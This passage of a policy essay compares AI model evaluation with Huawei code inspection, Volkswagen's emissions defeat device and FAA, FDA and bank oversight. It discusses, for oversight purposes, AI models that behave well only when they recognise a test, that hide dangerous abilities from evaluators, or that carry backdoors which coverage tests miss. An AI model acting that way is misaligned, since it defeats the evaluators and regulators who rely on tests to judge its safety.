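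In 2019 the board reported that the inspectors had found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in one release of a mobile base station's software. The copies came from four versions of OpenSSL, and anyone fixing a flaw in the library would have had to find and replace them all. Testing the equipment from outside probably wouldn't have revealed the copies.

But telecoms equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. The same source code can produce different binaries if the compiler, its settings or the date of the build differs. To confirm that a binary in a British network came from the code they had read, inspectors had to repeat Huawei's build and get the same file. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to do this reliably. In 2018, eight years after the centre opened, the board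 gave only limited assurance, partly because inspectors still could not match the deployed software to the code they had inspected.

Part of this problem is easier for AI, because the file of weights that an evaluator tests can be the same file that later runs, with no compiler in between. But British inspectors could get the binaries from the operators, who owned the equipment, while API users have no such access to the weights. The statistical and hardware checks described earlier partly substitute for that access.

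Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions threatened the company's supply of chips. The findings about its code hadn't been enough to exclude it.

### Volkswagen: a product that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected laboratory testing from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked properly during a test, but the software weakened them on the road.

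Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without seeing any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. They put portable instruments in three cars and published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

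The road tests didn't explain the cause of the high emissions, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. It later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. In 2017 researchers who had analysed the engine software published an account of how the cars recognised a test.

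An AI evaluator's equivalent of a road test is to measure the model on real work, from ordinary accounts, and compare the results with its formal evaluation. This should catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, provided the bad behaviour is common enough to show up and someone can recognise it. It works less well for hidden abilities. The Jetta's excess emissions could be measured on any ordinary journey, but a model hiding its skill at building weapons might never show it to an honest user.

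### Where the comparison with AI holds

| | What officials may see | Who looks, and where | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | The development record, including source code | FAA engineers and the manufacturer's delegated staff, mostly at the company | No approval of the design |
| FDA | Submitted documents, plus records and processes at the factory | Reviewers at the agency and investigators at the site | No clearance, or a ban on sales |
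| Bank supervisors | All the bank's affairs, including its models | Examiners, many of them working in the largest banks | Orders and fines |
| CAISSI | Whatever the vendor agrees to provide | The centre's staff and other agencies' experts, usually through an API | No announced penalty |

The three regulators' experience suggests that deep access can coexist with trade secrets. The FAA and bank examiners see sensitive material but leave most of it with the companies. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI companies borrow such methods, including on-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks for visitors. These methods would suit remote or on-site access to weights better than a copy held in a government building.

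The comparison also supports matching the level of access to the decision that the evaluation informs. Regulators accept query-based tests of a bank's vendor models, whose errors usually cost money and show up in later results. They expect much more evidence for a ventilator or an autopilot. By the same reasoning, the GenAI.mil office might need only API access to evaluate a tool that drafts routine emails, but much deeper access to evaluate an agent that can reroute ships.

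### Where it fails

The biggest difference between source code and model weights is that an engineer can read source code and work out what each part does. Regulators rarely read all of it, but they can check the relevant lines when they have a specific doubt, and anyone who checked JPMorgan's formula could have seen the wrong divisor. Reading a trillion weights at one a second would take more than 31,000 years and explain almost nothing, because no single weight implements a requirement. Methods for auditing a model's internals are improving, but regulators can't yet use them to settle a doubt about a model the way they can settle one about a spreadsheet by reading its formulas.

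DO-178C's coverage tests don't work for language models. The program that runs one is short and consists mostly of multiplications, so a few prompts would execute nearly all of its code. A developer could report almost complete coverage for a model with a backdoor, because the trigger sends different numbers through the same code.

The FDA's experience shows that regulators can manage without readable code when a product has a narrow purpose. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, and many do one job, such as marking possible tumours on a scan. A company can test such a device on thousands of scans with known diagnoses. Nobody can list everything that users will ask a general-purpose chatbot to do, so an AI evaluator has to choose which uses to test. That choice is easier for a defence office testing a model for logistics planning than for CAISSI, which has to consider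 any use that could threaten national security.

Regulators of aircraft and cars can also publish their tests, because a physical part such as a wing can't be trained to pass them. Software can exploit a predictable test, as Volkswagen's did with emissions tests, and the risk is greater with AI. An AI evaluator therefore has to keep some tests secret from the company it inspects, which the FAA rarely needs to do. This is a reason not to copy the FAA's practice of working on the manufacturer's premises, unless the evaluators can run their secret tests elsewhere.

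These regulators differ from AI evaluators most in their legal powers. Volkswagen confessed when it stood to lose approval for its next cars, and a pump maker that turns away an inspector can't lawfully sell its pumps. In the United States, no law in force lets an agency withhold approval of a new AI model because the vendor refused a test. The European Commission can fine vendors and restrict a model already on the market. American agencies' one comparable power is to refuse to buy a model. They could make a purchase conditional on an FAA-style index of the model's components, notice of every change and the right to inspect on the vendor's premises. This power is weaker than refusing a type certificate, which keeps an aircraft out of the whole American market, because the vendor loses only one customer.
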